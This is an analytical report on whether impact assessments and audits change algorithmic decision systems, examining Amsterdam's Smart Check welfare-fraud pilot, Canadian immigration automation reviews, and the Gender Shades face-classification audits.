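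Experiments of this kind are rare. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reanalyses what was probably the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges. It was the only such experiment for which the researchers could find full public results. The trial measured the effect of a tool. Measuring the effect of an assessment would require comparing assessed tools with unassessed ones.

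### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The best-documented case is Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam's welfare department began designing in 2019. At the time, caseworkers screened each benefits application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. An investigation could also delay money that the applicant needed.

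Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of faulty applications. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The model scored applications on 15 factors, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The city chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect, and left out gender, nationality and obvious proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

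#### Outside advice

The city completed a data protection impact assessment and a separate human rights assessment. Both appear in *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the public Dutch Algorithm Register. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

In March 2022 the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, advised the city to stop the project. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and the council considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find them. It also objected to treating a person's age as a sign of fraud. After this consultation, the city went ahead but redesigned the system to remove age and some other variables.

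#### Bias tests and correction

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

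Another measure gave the opposite result. Among the people the model flagged, the flag was wrong for 40% of Dutch nationals and 33% of the others. The city chose its measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To correct the model, analysts changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave people with a Western nationality more weight and people with a non-Western nationality less. Among the remaining cases, they did the opposite. This almost closed the gap on the city's chosen measure, but the gap in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong had already been more likely than other people to be flagged, and that difference also grew.

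The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they automate a decision. It found that they were biased in the opposite direction from the first model.

| Who did the screening | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, on past applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model, on past applications | Almost equal | Men |
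| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women |

#### The live pilot

Before the pilot, the city wrote in the register that the model chose applications for investigation better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications and ended in August 2023. It started in April according to openresearch.amsterdam, or in June according to Lighthouse Reports. An employee checked each flag before a full investigation began, but a wrongful flag could now affect a real applicant.

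According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations increased but the chance of finding a faulty application barely changed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The system may have flagged too many applications because cases worth investigating were far more common in its training data than in ordinary applications. A threshold higher than 0.56 could have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The employees who judged whether a flag was right may themselves have been biased, since the city admitted that these judgments were subjective.

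In its more favourable evaluation, the city concluded that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two methods on the same applications. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so journalists had to rely on totals that the city calculated for them. The city also couldn't reproduce all of its earlier figures.

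The pilot may also have been too small to show whether the model was biased. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, or about 22% more. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. Such a gap is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that the model discriminates.

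#### Why the city stopped

The project team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, refused, and in late November 2023 he told the city council that he had decided to end the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The council agreed in April 2024 not to resume the project. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

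The live pilot led to the project's end because it contradicted the results that had persuaded the city to continue. The impact assessments and Deloitte's review had not stopped the project, and the bias tests had led only to corrections. But the team still wanted to continue after seeing the same pilot results as Groot Wassink. He was responsible for the welfare department and therefore not independent of it, but he had to defend the model before an elected council. In early November, the researcher Hans de Zwart, who had advised the city on Smart Check, had also recommended ending it. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes mounting political pressure. In a city whose council cared less about algorithms, the same pilot might have led to a new version.

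The city's condition for continuing was also too strict for any test to meet. Groot Wassink wanted certainty that the model would not cause unintended discrimination. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that people can only really identify discrimination after it has happened.

#### The lessons people drew

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told the journalists that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. He thought the city had perhaps started with one of the most complicated systems. De Zwart considers the idea itself mistaken, because it means judging what people will do by their past behaviour. He would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, thought that the city's many procedures had obscured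 political questions, such as whether profiling is justified at all.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, has a different objection, that ending the pilot returned applicants to caseworkers whose decisions the city's own analysis had found biased. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminated, though she opposed the model from the start. The case shows that evidence can lead a city to drop a system, but not that applicants were better off afterwards.

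The city planned to examine its human decisions. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the council, describes a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks show how often people nobody suspected have made mistakes. If investigators suspected women more often but random checks found that women and men made mistakes equally often, the city would have good evidence of bias. The city also promised a separate report on human bias, which has been delayed several times.

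### What changed in Canada

Canadian peer reviews can include the department's reply, which makes it possible to trace some changes. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) built a tool that automatically confirms eligibility in routine applications for certain work permits. Officers still check whether the applicant is admissible to Canada and make the final decision. In IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, data scientists from Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reviewed the tool's documents and had no significant concerns.

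The reviewers recommended that IRCC name the team responsible for monitoring the tool and explain how it would train officers not to relax their own checks once the tool had confirmed an applicant's eligibility. IRCC revised its quality-assurance plan to define responsibilities for monitoring. Under the plan, staff fully reassess a random sample of applications twice a week. On training, IRCC mostly described existing measures, including a manual that leaves out the tool's rules so that officers rely less on the tool.

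IRCC reported no change to the tool, so the review seems to have affected how the department supervises it, partly through better documentation of existing practice. IRCC's reply came too early to show whether officers became less strict. The department could test this by hiding the tool's result from officers in a random half of cases and comparing their admissibility decisions.

Reviews from before the 2023 amendments are harder to trace because departments didn't have to publish them, as the *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* points out.

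A published AIA also gives little evidence of whether the assessment led to the safeguards it lists. The Government of Canada's assessment of a machine-learning model for employment insurance lists random manual spot checks as a safeguard. The department may have added the checks because of the questionnaire, or planned them before starting it. An early draft of the project plan could show which, but departments don't have to publish one.

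No published record clearly attributes the end of a Canadian system to an AIA or a peer review. The Public Health Agency of Canada abandoned a project that searched public social media posts for warning signs of suicide, giving cost and "methodologies" among its reasons, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. "Methodologies" could refer to a problem that an assessment found, but it could equally mean that the method didn't work.

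Other projects have grown. Two 2018 pilots that sort visa applications became permanent. A similar tool for the partners of people in Canada dates from 2021, and in May 2024 IRCC expanded this kind of automation to all spousal and partner applications, according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*. A good assessment should let a good tool proceed, so expansion doesn't mean that the assessments failed.

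Assessments also don't guarantee that people are treated equally once a tool is running. The Canadian Bar Association reports that Canada's Auditor General recommended that the immigration department review differences in processing times caused by its automation tools and move more staff to complex cases that need manual work. The Auditor General based this recommendation on what happened to applicants, which an assessment completed before launch cannot examine. The housing tool could create the same disparity in processing times.

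The federal AI register will help only a little in showing whether assessments change systems and decisions. According to Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, each entry gives a system's status, such as "in development" or "retired". That status doesn't show whether a system ended because of its cost, a failed test or an impact assessment. The register would be far more useful if entries had to include the reason a system ended.

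### Gender Shades and the effect of publicity

Unlike the Amsterdam and Canadian cases, an older case from the United States includes measurements from before and after an audit, as well as figures for companies that the audit didn't cover. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that classified faces as male or female. Products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018.

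In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is the highest group error rate minus the lowest, in percentage points.

| Company | In the original audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
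| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 |

All three audited companies released new versions within about seven months. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 18 to 30 percentage points. IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that the audit influenced them. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors at once pressured each of them to respond.

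The comparison with Amazon and Kairos has two weaknesses. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so they may also have improved. The researchers also chose Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to police, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the original study. Testing all five products at the start and then choosing at random which companies to name would have been a stronger design.

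The choice of test also affected how large the improvement looked. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only results with a confidence score of at least 99%. A company that assesses itself could make the same choice and report it truthfully.

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) then checked whether the improvements extended to other tasks. They tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. Researchers had already publicly audited Microsoft's and Amazon's software for gender classification, but not Clarifai's.

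| Company | Gap between best and worst group, gender | Gap between best and worst group, age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. All three products were much less accurate at estimating age, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the study has no earlier age results to compare. Still, a housing company under public pressure over its results for disabled applicants might improve those and leave its results for self-employed applicants unchanged.

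In June 2020, after large protests for racial equality, IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon announced limits on sales to police. The audits had helped make the technology controversial, but the protests probably influenced the timing at least as much.

*Gender Shades* was independent research, so it is better evidence for publishing comparable test results than for requiring companies to assess themselves. The AI Act creates little of the pressure that comes from publishing such results, since providers can keep their test reports private and choose their own metrics.

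### Older kinds of assessment

Governments have required environmental impact assessments since the 1970s, and their effects are just as hard to prove. If planners move a road away from a wetland after an assessment, they might have moved it anyway, or they might have drawn the first route expecting to give something up. A convincing study would need the planners' private plans from before the assessment, as well as similar roads that were exempt. The law may also leave the final choice open. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects but not to choose the least harmful option.

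Data protection assessments are closer to the EU's fundamental rights assessment. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) interviewed privacy professionals, a few of whom had also assessed fundamental rights. One had used the method that Amsterdam applied to Smart Check. Another worried that assessing rights would intrude on the work of other teams. A third argued that organisations should deal with privacy throughout a system's development and not just assess its risks. A particular concern was that risks to human rights are difficult to measure.

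These interviews suggest why an assessment may leave a design unchanged. If nobody knows which team is responsible for a risk, or how to measure it, the engineers have nothing specific to correct. Interviews can't show how often this happens, and assessors may not see what developers do with their assessments.

The effect of tax audits is easier to measure. Raji and colleagues cite studies from Australia and Malaysia in which companies paid more tax after auditors examined how they prepared their accounts as well as the accounts themselves. This supports checking how an AI provider ran its tests as well as reading its report. The comparison is limited because a tax office can calculate what a company owes, while nobody has agreed on an acceptable miss rate for a benefits tool.

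### Why an effect is so hard to prove

The cases that outsiders can study are unusual. Amsterdam gave journalists its models and documents and ran the journalists' tests on its own data. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups more often, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. An organisation willing to open its files is probably also more willing to stop a bad project, so Amsterdam's response may not be typical. Journalists also have more reason to investigate a failed pilot than one where an early test led to a small, useful correction.

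A randomised trial of assessments would avoid this problem but would need far more projects than most governments have. If departments dropped 10% of projects without an assessment and 20% with one, researchers would need about 200 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In April 2024, the Canadian portal held 18 AIAs. The Gujarat trial can't show the effect of having an audit either, because all the plants in it had auditors.

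Existing rules create some useful comparisons. The Canadian directive didn't cover decisions about government staff until 2023, so researchers could compare recruitment tools from before and after that change with tools for the public, which the directive already covered. In the EU, the duties for Annex III uses start eight months before those for regulated products. Both comparisons are imperfect because organisations can prepare early and the groups of systems differ in other ways. Researchers who want to use the EU dates should begin collecting information on systems before December 2027.

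The cut-off in the Canadian questionnaire offers another way to test whether the requirements reduce harm. Systems with 61 and 62 mitigation points should be much alike, but only those with 62 get the 15% deduction, which can place them under less strict requirements. If the stricter requirements protect people, systems just below the cut-off should cause less harm than those just above it. However, teams can see the points while they fill in the form, and a team that searches for one more point may differ from a team that doesn't. A cluster of scores at exactly 62 would at least show that the cut-off influences how departments answer.

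The largest effect of requiring assessments could be hard to see, because officials may abandon harmful projects before assessing them. Suppose that officials in a government have 100 ideas for automated systems, 30 of them harmful. Because they would have to publish an assessment, they drop 20 of the harmful ideas before starting one. They assess the other 80, and one assessment stops a harmful project. The public record would show one cancellation in 80 assessments, or about 1%, although the requirement had prevented 21 of the 30 harmful systems.

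Deterrence can also harm the public. A small department might give up a simple tool that would have paid eligible families sooner, because it has nobody to do the paperwork. That loss would not appear in the portal either. Budget requests and cancelled tenders could reveal some of these abandoned ideas, but only if officials had to write down why they gave them up.
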